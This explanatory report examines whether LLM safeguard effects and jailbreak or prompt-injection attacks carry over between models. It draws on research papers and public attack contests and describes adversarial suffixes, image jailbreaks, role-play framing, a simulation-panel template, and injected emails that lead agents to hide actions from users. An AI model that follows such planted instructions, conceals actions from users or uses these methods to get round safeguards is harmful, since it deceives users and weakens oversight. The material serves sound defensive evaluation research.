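# Do Safeguard Results Transfer Between Language Models?

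## What it means for a safeguard result to carry over

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes answers by making one prediction after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, as do agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as sending email, searching files and running code. Developers and their customers add safeguards, which are measures intended to stop a model from giving harmful output or taking harmful actions. They then test the safeguards by attacking the model.

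Each safeguard test is run on a particular model. The people who rely on the result often use a different one, because they bought from another supplier, chose a cheaper version, or can't get the tested model now that its supplier has withdrawn it. A safeguard that stopped nine out of ten attacks on the tested model may stop more, fewer or none on theirs.

### Attacks, and where a safeguard can sit

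Language models usually go through several stages of training, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Pre-training on raw internet text gives the model its general ability. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of ideal answers, and after that they use reinforcement learning, in which people compare answers and the model is trained toward the kind they prefer. Developers use these later stages to teach the model to refuse certain requests. A company that builds a product on the model may not change any of this training. It writes standing instructions (the system prompt), connects documents and tools, and chooses settings. Users and attackers both face the whole system, meaning the model together with its instructions, documents, tools and settings.

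A jailbreak is a prompt that lets a user get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In one common class, role-play, the user has the model adopt a persona whose habits conflict with its safety rules. Other classes disguise the request, for instance by encoding it or translating it into a rare language. In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user's wishes. NIST calls this form "indirect" prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" for a wider family of attacks. The attack is possible because a model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's text through the same channel.

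*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, sorts safeguards by where they act. Some change the model through training, some are instructions in the system prompt, and others steer the choice of words while the model composes its answer. Filters, which are separate programs or models, check what goes into the main model or what comes out. NIST adds the approach of designing the system assuming that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and limiting what the model can then do. For example, an assistant that reads email from strangers would not be able to make payments.

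Many developers now combine these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing use of safety-trained models together with input filters, output filters and other monitors, but it also reports that attackers still succeed at a high rate and that there is much less real-world evidence for some techniques than for others. Combining measures makes it harder to tell how much each one contributes. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a separate survey of filters and similar external checks, counts the attacks that a filter lets through separately from the attacks that succeed, because a jailbreak must get past both the filter and the model's own training. For example, a filter that blocks 60 out of 100 attacks adds no protection if the model would have refused those same 60.

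Xu and colleagues class training-based safeguards as specific to one model, and most filters and instructions as portable. Portable here means only that the safeguard can be installed on another model. A company can put the same safety instructions in front of any model in a minute without knowing how they will affect its behavior.

### Two ways to state the same effect

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a rule (such as a search for certain phrases) or another model. The rate describes particular attacks on a particular system, scored by a particular judge, and is not a fixed property of the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the result of a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years,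 against 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, and concluding that the new treatment is better for other patients requires further support.

The safeguard effect is the attack success rate without the safeguard minus the rate with it, on the same model and the same attacks. If a safeguard brings the rate from 50% down to 20%, its effect is 30 percentage points. Dividing this effect by the starting rate of 50% gives a relative reduction of 60%. Xu and colleagues use the relative figure and call it the defense success rate.

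The two figures can differ on which model a safeguard helped more, as an example from the same survey shows. An automated tool that produces variants of ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded 23% of the time on Meta's Llama-3-8B and 85% of the time on Mistral's Mistral-7B, both small open models. A short safety reminder in the system prompt cut the success rate by about 93% on Llama and about 70% on Mistral, but the drop in percentage points was much larger on Mistral, at about 60 compared with about 21.5 on Llama. Neither figure alone gives the remaining success rate, which was about 1.5% on Llama and 25% on Mistral.

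The effect in points equals the relative reduction times the starting rate, so no safeguard could have removed more than 23 points on Llama. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) discusses data on a blood-pressure treatment that cut the risk of stroke by 40% in two groups of patients. In the group where 15 people in 1,000 would otherwise have had a stroke, the treatment lowered the risk by 0.6 percentage points. In the group where 2 in 10 would have had one, it lowered the risk by 8 points. Doctors would have to treat 167 people in the first group to prevent one stroke, but only 13 in the second. A claim that a safeguard works "equally well" on two models therefore means little unless it specifies the scale, such as relative reduction or percentage points, and the starting rates should be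 reported with it.

### Three things "it transfers" can mean

The source model is the one on which someone developed or first tested a safeguard, and the target model is the one on which they then try it. Safeguard transfer means that the effect on the source model predicts the effect on the target model. People use the term for at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the safeguard helps on the target model at all. A stronger claim is that it helps by a similar amount. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) defines external validity across families in much the same way, but requires a treatment to have exactly the same effect on a stand-in model as on the target model from a different family. That is a strict standard, and in practice someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The comparison also depends on the scale, since the reminder's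 effects on Llama and Mistral look fairly similar as relative reductions (93% and 70%) but very different in points.

The remaining claim is that the safeguard that did best on the source model is also the best available option on the target. This can be true even when the sizes of the effects change. Suppose two safeguards remove 30 and 20 points on the source model but only 15 and 10 on the target. Both lose half their effect, but a buyer who picked the better one from the source results still picked correctly. The order can also flip when the effects barely change. If the safeguards remove 30 and 27 points on the source and 28 and 29 on the target, each effect has changed by only two points, but a buyer who relied on the source results would pick the worse safeguard and lose one point. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied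 safeguards tuned on one model to others and found that the choice of source model can also matter.

### Why shared attacks do not imply shared remedies

Attack transfer means that an attack developed on the source model also succeeds on the target model. Even if the same attacks break both models, the same safeguard may not fix both, as the following invented example shows.

Testers run the same 100 attacks on models A and B, and each model fails on 40 of them, so both have an attack success rate of 40%. But 35 of A's failures are role-play attacks, compared with 10 of B's. The testers then add a safeguard that stops every role-play attack and nothing else.

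| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful role-play attacks | 35 | 10 |
| Other successful attacks | 5 | 30 |
| Total without the safeguard | 40 | 40 |
| Total with the safeguard | 5 | 30 |
| Safeguard effect | 35 points | 10 points |
| Relative reduction | 87.5% | 25% |

The safeguard stopped all the role-play it met on both models, but role-play accounted for a different share of each model's failures. Someone could have predicted the 10 points without running the safeguard on B, but they would have needed a breakdown of B's failures by class, not just the overall rate of 40%.

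Replaying on B the attacks that succeeded on A would not have supplied that breakdown. A test of attack transfer counts how many of the attacks that succeed on A also succeed on B. Here that count is at most 15, because only 10 role-play attacks succeed on B and only 5 attacks of the other kind succeed on A. The safeguard's value on B depends on all 40 attacks that succeed there, and the test would omit at least 25 of them because they never worked on A.

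Many safeguards work only if the model complies with them, which the example leaves out by assuming that the safeguard stops all role-play on either model. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, set up simulations in which one agent, the defender, held a person's private information and another, the attacker, tried to extract it. A search procedure improved the attacker's and the defender's instructions in turn, with GPT-4.1 mini, a mid-sized OpenAI model, in both roles. The researchers then used five other models as the defender. They scored leakage from 0%, where nothing leaks, to 100%, where everything leaks in the defender's first action.

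The attacks carried over well. One that relied on false claims of consent raised leakage on all five new defenders, including from 7.0% to 43.9% on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A simple instruction to confirm consent before sharing brought that down to 5.1%. The more elaborate safeguard, a step-by-step procedure for checking identity, carried over less well. On GPT-4.1 mini, replacing the simpler instruction with this procedure cut leakage under an impersonation attack from 42.2% to 7.1%. The same change raised leakage from 9.4% to 11.6% on Qwen3-32B and lowered it only from 17.1% to 16.1% on the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models cannot follow such a detailed procedure. Part of the reason may also be that the impersonation attack caused less leakage on those models to begin with, so there was less to remove. However, the larger GPT-4.1 also started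 low, at 6.8%, and the procedure brought its leakage to zero.

### Who needs to know

A company choosing which safeguard to buy or build has published results from models it does not use, so it mostly needs the safeguards' ranking to hold on its own model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends testing each safeguard on one's own target model, since real safeguards can differ sharply in effect between models. The advice is sensible, although the safeguard tests behind it covered only two models with 20 prompts each, so a single prompt changes a rate by five percentage points. A company that runs an equally small test will have trouble telling two decent safeguards apart.

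For a vendor replacing the model inside an existing product, the amount matters more because customers expect the existing safeguard to keep working as before. Replacement is routine. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, reports that providers retire model versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release. A single user request may also pass through several model calls, including a safety check, and the guide recommends validating each one again when the model changes.

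After a model change, a safeguard can fail by flagging too many harmless prompts as well as by missing attacks. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that flag a prompt when a score computed from the model's internal activity reaches a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model while keeping the probe and threshold the same. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so a vendor that blocks flagged prompts would turn away about one legitimate request in seven. A standard check, which measures whether harmful prompts still tend to score above harmless ones, detected no problem in any of the 18 comparisons. The probe could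 still tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but its threshold was now in the wrong place. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase.

A regulator reading a test report has a different problem, because someone else chose the model, the attacks and the judge. Suppose the report covers model A from the example and has the accurate headline that the safeguard eliminates 87.5% of successful attacks. If the public uses a system built on model B, which fails just as often without the safeguard, the regulator would expect 5 attacks in 100 to succeed, but 30 do. To catch the error, the regulator needs to know which system the testers attacked, whether it is the one on sale, and the success rates with and without the safeguard for each class of attack.

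## Attacks tried on many models

A direct way to compare models is to run attacks that worked on one model against others. Researchers have done this since 2023 and have reported results ranging from near-complete transfer to almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of attack they used and which attempts they counted.

### The 2023 claim and the attempts to repeat it

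*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) started the debate with an automated jailbreak. The program adds a string of text, called a suffix, to a harmful request and keeps altering it to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The suffixes were "universal", meaning that one suffix worked with many different requests. The program needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it can build suffixes only on open models, whose files anyone can download. But those suffixes also worked on closed models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard, so an attacker could apparently develop an attack on a free model and then use it against a commercial one.

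Later tests found much less transfer. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested suffixes of this kind on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. One experiment used suffixes built on 21 different groups of source models. These had almost no effect on Llama 2 Chat and Starling, which had been trained on comparisons showing which answers were preferred. They worked much more often on models such as Koala and Saferpaca, which had learned only from example answers. Two preference-trained models are too few to show that the training method caused the difference, but the models that resisted other models' suffixes were also hard to attack directly.

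Image attacks transferred even less. A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text, and an attacker who can see its internal calculations can adjust a picture's pixels until the model answers harmful requests. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried this on more than 40 open models. Every picture worked on the model they had built it for, but almost none had any effect on another model, even when the two shared a language model or image-processing component. Pictures they built against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

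The exceptions were attacks between nearly identical models. When two models started out identical and one was trained on some extra data, an image built to attack the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. Further training also weakened the attack on a single model. An image built after one pass through the training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% for no attack. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that continued training changes how the model represents its inputs. They did get strong transfer to a target by attacking eight of its close relatives together. They failed to find widely transferable image attacks, but don't claim that such attacks are impossible.

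Both kinds of attack exploit numerical details of particular networks. A deceptive email written by a person relies instead on the meaning of its words, which every language model has learned to some extent, so it is plausibly more likely to work on other models. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from public competitions.

### Two public competitions

The company Gray Swan AI organized two large contests in attacking AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, which ran for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings such as a medical clerk's office or an online shop. They got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times.

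The organizers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. A model failed a scenario if any of the ten attacks worked, so this result doesn't show that most individual attacks transferred. If each attack had an independent 30% chance of working, at least one of ten would work 97% of the time.

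Attacks that had worked on hard-to-break models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to work on many others. Some models, such as o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were vulnerable to attacks from almost every source model. Models from the same developer also tended to fail on similar attacks. The organizers cite two such pairs, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Participants wrote text for one place in the material the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or a web page, and did not talk to the agent directly. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails,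 and a planted marketing email makes the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply hid this from the user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The conditions favored the attackers, who could read the whole preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organizers also asked suppliers to switch off their filters, so the rates are for models without a safeguard that commercial systems often have.

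"Strong" and "weak" below refer only to how hard a model is to break. A strong model is not necessarily more capable. Across the Arena's 13 models, scores on a test of graduate-level science questions were only slightly related to the attack success rate, and the relation was not statistically significant.

### How to read the transfer matrix

Rerunning every attempt would have cost too much, so Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave them 2,679 attacks. They ran each one once on all 13 models and on two additional targets, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with its reasoning mode switched off. (Models that cannot process images skipped the scenarios that needed them and faced 2,449 attacks.)

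The transfer matrix has a row for each source model and a column for each target. Each cell gives the percentage of the source's attacks that succeeded on the target. Reading along a row shows how widely one model's attacks work, and reading down a column shows which attacks a given target is vulnerable to. The cells on the diagonal, where source and target are the same, show how often an attack worked again on the model it had already broken. These are some of the results:

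| Source model | Attacks replayed | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun on itself) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 in total | 1–5% | more than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The main result is the contrast between the top and bottom rows. Attacks that had broken the strongest model worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. Attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL often worked on other weak models but practically never on Opus. The 0% for Opus may be rounded, since one success in 276 would be 0.4%. Even with no successes, the true rate could be about 1%.

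The top row is less certain than the other because it rests on only 44 attacks. Chance could move a figure near the row's lower end by about 15 percentage points either way. The attacks are also not independent. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the contest's main results, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity.

Across all the attacks, Opus failed on 2.5%, Gemini 3 Pro on 16%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45% and Qwen3 VL on 53%. These rates depend on which attacks are in the set, and about 70% of the attacks came from successes against the seven weakest models. The set also includes attacks that had already broken the model being tested, which account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes against Opus. Excluding those attacks, Opus failed on at most about 1.7% of the attacks that had worked on other models.

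The replay also changed the models' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest attack success rate in the live contest, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier failed on more of the replayed attacks than Gemini did. A live contest measures how often people succeed when they can work on a particular model, while a replay tests each model on attacks written mostly for other models.

### How much of the asymmetry is arithmetic

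A smaller study, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern. It tested six models as agents on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each attack added a button or link surrounded by persuasive text, and succeeded if the agent clicked it. All six models faced the same 630 combinations of task and injection. GPT-5 clicked in 80 of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 273.

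Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1. In the other direction the figure was only 26.0%. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker should develop attacks on the strongest model and expect them to work on weaker ones. But both percentages describe the same 71 attacks, as the counts behind them show:

| | Worked on DeepSeek-R1 | Failed on DeepSeek-R1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
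| Worked on GPT-5 | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| Failed on GPT-5 | 202 | 348 | 550 |
| Total | 273 | 357 | 630 |

The same 71 attacks are about 89% of 80 but only 26% of 273. Whenever two models face the same attacks and one fails more often, the weaker model's successful attacks will transfer at the lower rate, because the same overlap is divided by a larger total. The asymmetry therefore gives no information beyond the two attack success rates.

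GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had twice as many successful attacks in common as the roughly 35 we would expect if they had failed independently. An attack that worked on DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely as an average one to work on GPT-5 (26% compared with 13%), and the ratio was the same in reverse (89% compared with 43%). Some of the overlap comes from the test's design, because buttons worked far better than links on every model and account for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5. If half of the injections used buttons, as the design suggests, the difference between buttons and links alone would raise the expected overlap to about 47.

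Such a matrix can also make a model look strong when it simply fails at most tasks, as may have happened with Llama 4 Maverick. Attacks succeeded on it only 17% of the time, and those that did worked on the other five models about 70% of the time on average, slightly more than the attacks that broke Claude Sonnet 3.7. Both numbers resemble those of the strong models, but Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, so it may often have failed to click the button for the same reason it failed at other tasks.

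The same arithmetic accounts for part of the Arena's matrix. A target that fails on 2.5% of all attacks will have low numbers in its column whatever the source, and one that fails on 53% will have high numbers. Comparing sources on a single target removes this effect. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks from Qwen3 VL succeeded 1% of the time and attacks from Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time, a difference that must come from the attacks.

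Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to beat strong safety training exploit more basic flaws in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks also work on weak models. That may be right, but the attacks on Opus may also have been better made, since only about one attempt in 200 succeeded there and only the successful ones were replayed. The matrix is consistent with both explanations.

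### What "source model" means in a contest

In a contest, the "source" of an attack is a model the attack worked on, not necessarily the one it was developed on. Participants in the Arena could switch freely between models, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that people may have adapted what worked on one model for use on another, which would inflate the transfer rates.

Some attacks probably spread this way. The organizers looked for groups of almost identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all written by one participant, that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This is good evidence that a template written in ordinary language can be close to universal, unlike most machine-made suffixes in later tests. But it also means that one person's template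 can be in the replay set under nine source models. The organizers removed exact duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so identical text could appear under two source models, and each copy could count as a transfer to the other model.

The problem is worse for the top row of the matrix. Suppose a participant develops an attack on a weak model, finds that it works on several others and finally tries it on Opus. If it succeeds there, it counts as one of the 44 attacks from Opus, and its success on the other models looks like transfer from strong to weak. The published counts do not show how often this happened, but tracing each attack back to the first model it broke would.

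Transfer rates are also hard to interpret because models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can work once and fail the next time. When the organizers reran attacks on their own source models, many failed. The rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models and for several weak ones, but well short of 100%. If attacks work half the time on two identical models, running each attack once will show about 50% transfer between them. The 44% at the low end of Opus's row should therefore be compared with Opus's own rerun rate. One run per attack is also too few to distinguish an attack that never works on a target from one that works a third of the time. TRAP had less of this problem, since three repeated runs on a sample of 120 tasks gave success rates within three points of each other.

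### Lower rates from other tests

Transfer looks much rarer in data from another contest, LLMail-Inject, in which participants sent malicious emails to a simulated email assistant. Russinovich (2026) used this data to calculate a transfer rate in *CounterSteer*, while testing a new safeguard. The contest used two models behind the same safeguards, and some teams sent an identical email to both. Of the emails that had worked on one model, 14.3% (44 of 307) also worked on the other. Counting each pair of submissions once gives 7.7%. The rate also varied with the safeguard in place, from 4.5% to 38.9%, although those figures come from small samples. Teams chose which emails to resend, so the resent emails may not be representative of the others.

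Russinovich then replayed 2,018 successful texts on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which the contest had not used. A few texts had beaten more than one level of the contest, so there were 2,052 attempts, of which 128 (6.2%) succeeded. The low rate was partly due to the scenario's instructions, which told the assistant to ignore commands in emails. In a test with 256 attempts, removing those instructions raised the success rate from 7.0% to 25.4%. Attack transfer rates therefore depend on the target system's safeguards as well as its model, so comparing two bare models can give a very different result from comparing two products.

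The class of attack mattered even more. Emails that forged parts of the conversation, such as a fake message from the user, worked 10% to 30% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and a Qwen model. Emails that used encoding or other disguises to get past detectors worked about 0.4% of the time. Participants had needed those disguises to beat the contest's filters, but the disguises were of little use against a different model without the filters.

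In their survey of jailbreaks, Xu and colleagues also found large differences between types of attack. They built prompts on four source models and tested them on three other target models, all open. The average success rate on the targets ranged from 3.7% for an attack that writes requests in cipher to 43.4% for one that optimizes the prompt until the model starts its answer by agreeing. As the survey defines them, these rates include prompts that had failed on the source model, whereas the competitions left such prompts out. For three of the 13 methods, the prompts succeeded more often on the targets than on the source models, probably because the targets were weaker.

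The percentages in these four studies therefore answer different questions:

| Study | Attacks counted | Share that worked on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | A selection of successes, up to nine per model and scenario | From 0% (Qwen3 VL to Opus) to 81% (Opus to its easiest target) |
| Korgul and colleagues | All successes among 630 fixed injections | 26% to 90%, depending on the pair |
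| Russinovich | Successes that a team chose to resend unchanged | 14.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | All prompts built on the source, including failures | 3.7% to 43.4%, depending on the method |

The survey also shows that the ranking of models from weakest to strongest depends on the attack. Attacks that beat strong models usually beat weaker ones too, but one method, which hides a harmful request inside an ordinary task such as writing code, did not. When Xu and colleagues ran each method directly on ten models, this one succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% on o1-mini. It never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max, although that model had a higher average attack success rate than the other two.

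### Choosing attacks for a test

Developers often test a new model by running a stored set of known attacks. The matrices suggest that the result depends heavily on where those attacks came from. A developer who uses attacks that broke weak models learns something useful if the new model fails, but very little if it passes. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked essentially everything that had broken Qwen3 VL, yet people in the same contest still broke it in about a third of the scenarios.

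The 95 attacks that the Arena's organizers published are an extreme case, because they had all worked on Qwen3 VL and on none of the closed models. The organizers kept the more dangerous attacks for the AI companies concerned and for government institutes. This precaution is sensible, but it means that every closed model would score close to zero on the public set, even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate of all. A company could not use these attacks to tell the best closed model from the worst.

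Attacks that have beaten strong models make a harder test, but there are few of them. Passing that test would still not show that a model can withstand people who study it and adjust their approach. In the Arena, participants kept succeeding against every model at a roughly steady rate as they made more attempts, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. A developer who wants to know how well a strong model resists attacks needs to have people attack that model.

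Stored attacks also become less useful as models change. Gemini 3 Pro, which nobody had attacked in the contest, failed on 16% of the replayed set, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini 2.5 Pro figure includes 344 attacks that had already broken that model, but it would still be between 37% and 44% without them. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models. Their published matrix covers models from 2025.

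A replay set that rarely works also limits how much a safeguard can appear to help, because the safeguard can't lower the attack success rate below zero. On the Arena's full set, a perfect safeguard would lower the rate by 53 percentage points on Qwen3 VL and by 2.5 on Opus. A tester who saw only those two numbers might conclude that the safeguard barely works on Opus, when few of the attacks worked on Opus even without it.

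## Why models share some weaknesses and not others

Replaying attacks on other models shows which ones transfer, but not why. Researchers have offered three main explanations. Models trained on similar data may represent it in similar ways, so that an attack that works on one also works on another. Developers may leave similar gaps in their models' safety training. And some attacks may exploit quirks of the source model, so they should fail on other models. All three explanations can be true, each for different attacks.

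### The idea's origin in image recognition

Researchers first studied the question in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "cat". An attacker can fool a classifier with a change too small for a person to see, and the altered picture often fools other classifiers too. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far they had to alter a handwritten digit before a classifier changed its answer. For most pairs of classifiers, the points where their answers changed were closer to each other than to the original digit. An alteration that went well past this point for one classifier therefore usually changed the other's answer too.

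Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a reason why models share weaknesses. A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the category, including patterns too faint for people to notice. To test this, they altered pictures until a classifier put them in the wrong category, then labeled them with that category, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone, and it did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The faint patterns must therefore have carried real information about the categories. Other classifiers are likely to learn the same patterns, and an attacker who manipulates those patterns can fool every classifier that relies on them.

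Ilyas and colleagues accept that such attacks can also have other causes. Models don't always share weaknesses, either. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a set of digits on which attacks did not transfer between two simple kinds of classifier.

### Measuring strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked whether similar representations also explain why attacks transfer between language models. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each response from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (a fully helpful answer).

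A single response would have been a poor guide, because for nearly one prompt in five the ten scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1. Angell and colleagues therefore calculated two figures for each prompt and model from the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. A prompt counted as breaking the target model if its success on that model was at least 0.5.

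Measuring the similarity of two models is harder. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, which it revises layer by layer. Comparing two models' lists directly makes little sense, because the lists can differ in length and each model arranges its numbers in its own way. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model represents as close together. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through every model, took the representation about four-fifths of the way through the layers, and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors. If we call each pairing of a prompt with one of its neighbors a link, then:

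similarity = number of links found in both models / number of links found in at least one

Here is an invented case with four prompts and one neighbor each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbor in model A | Nearest neighbor in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Poem about soup |
| Poem about soup | Poem about rain | Soup recipe |
| Poem about rain | Poem about soup | Poem about soup |

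Model A groups the prompts by task, while model B puts the two soup prompts together. The models share two of the six distinct links, those in the first and last rows, so their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The real measure uses 100 neighbors per prompt, and a similarity of 0.28 means that the two models share about 44 of the 100 on average. By chance they would share one.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted whether it broke the other (the target). Their measure is the probability that a prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than one that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. They calculated this with each model as the source and averaged the two values.

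Highly similar pairs never scored poorly, so high similarity was a good sign that two models shared weaknesses. Low similarity was not very informative, because dissimilar pairs varied and some scored as well as similar ones. The relationship looked stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six were versions of Llama 70B. Angell and colleagues also chose the four-fifths depth because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship would probably be somewhat weaker on new models.

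The score measures how attacks rank by strength, not how often they succeed. The same prompts can be strongest against two models even if one model fails ten times as often. The similarity measure also requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot calculate it for closed models and must compare responses instead.

### Making two models more alike

Similar models often come from the same developer, who may have used the same data and the same safety training for both. Either could cause shared weaknesses even if similar representations had no effect of their own. To isolate the effect of similarity, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar and measured whether attacks transferred more between them.

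The researchers trained one model, the student, on answers to 52,000 harmless instructions from a teacher model in another family. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training. They used none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests, so the training data did not show what the teacher refuses. When Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B was trained on answers from Google's Gemma-2 27B, the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors in 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

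Attack transfer also rose. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student succeeded more on the teacher after the training than before, whatever threshold the researchers set for "strong". New suffixes built on the trained student also worked better on the teacher than those built on the original student.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it compares the same student before and after. The developer, original training data and original safety training stayed the same, so they cannot explain the increase. The teacher didn't change either, so the overlap grew because the set of prompts that broke the student changed.

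The experiment does not rule out other causes. The student also picked up the teacher's style of answering, which may itself affect attack transfer. The training may also have made the student harder to break. In that case, fewer prompts would count as strong on it, and those few might work better on any model. To rule this out, researchers could train a copy of the student on a third model's answers and check whether attack transfer to the original teacher rises less. Similarity also jumped early in training and then leveled off, while attack transfer followed a different curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

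*One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal representations of Llama-2-7B Chat to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version of the model. The predictor was right about 75% of the time, without having been trained on that version.

### The refusal direction

Similar representations explain why two models might misread the same prompt, but not how a misreading switches off a safeguard. One candidate is the refusal direction, which Arditi and others described in 2024. To find it, researchers average a model's internal numbers over many harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

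refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

Adding this difference to the model's internal numbers makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction to study when suffixes transfer. On each of four open models, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. For each combination they calculated the "push", or how far the suffix moved the request's representation away from refusal. A larger push made success more likely on all four models and was the strongest predictor on three. On the fourth, Vicuna, the request's initial position along the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity in meaning between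 the new request and the one the suffix was built for explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

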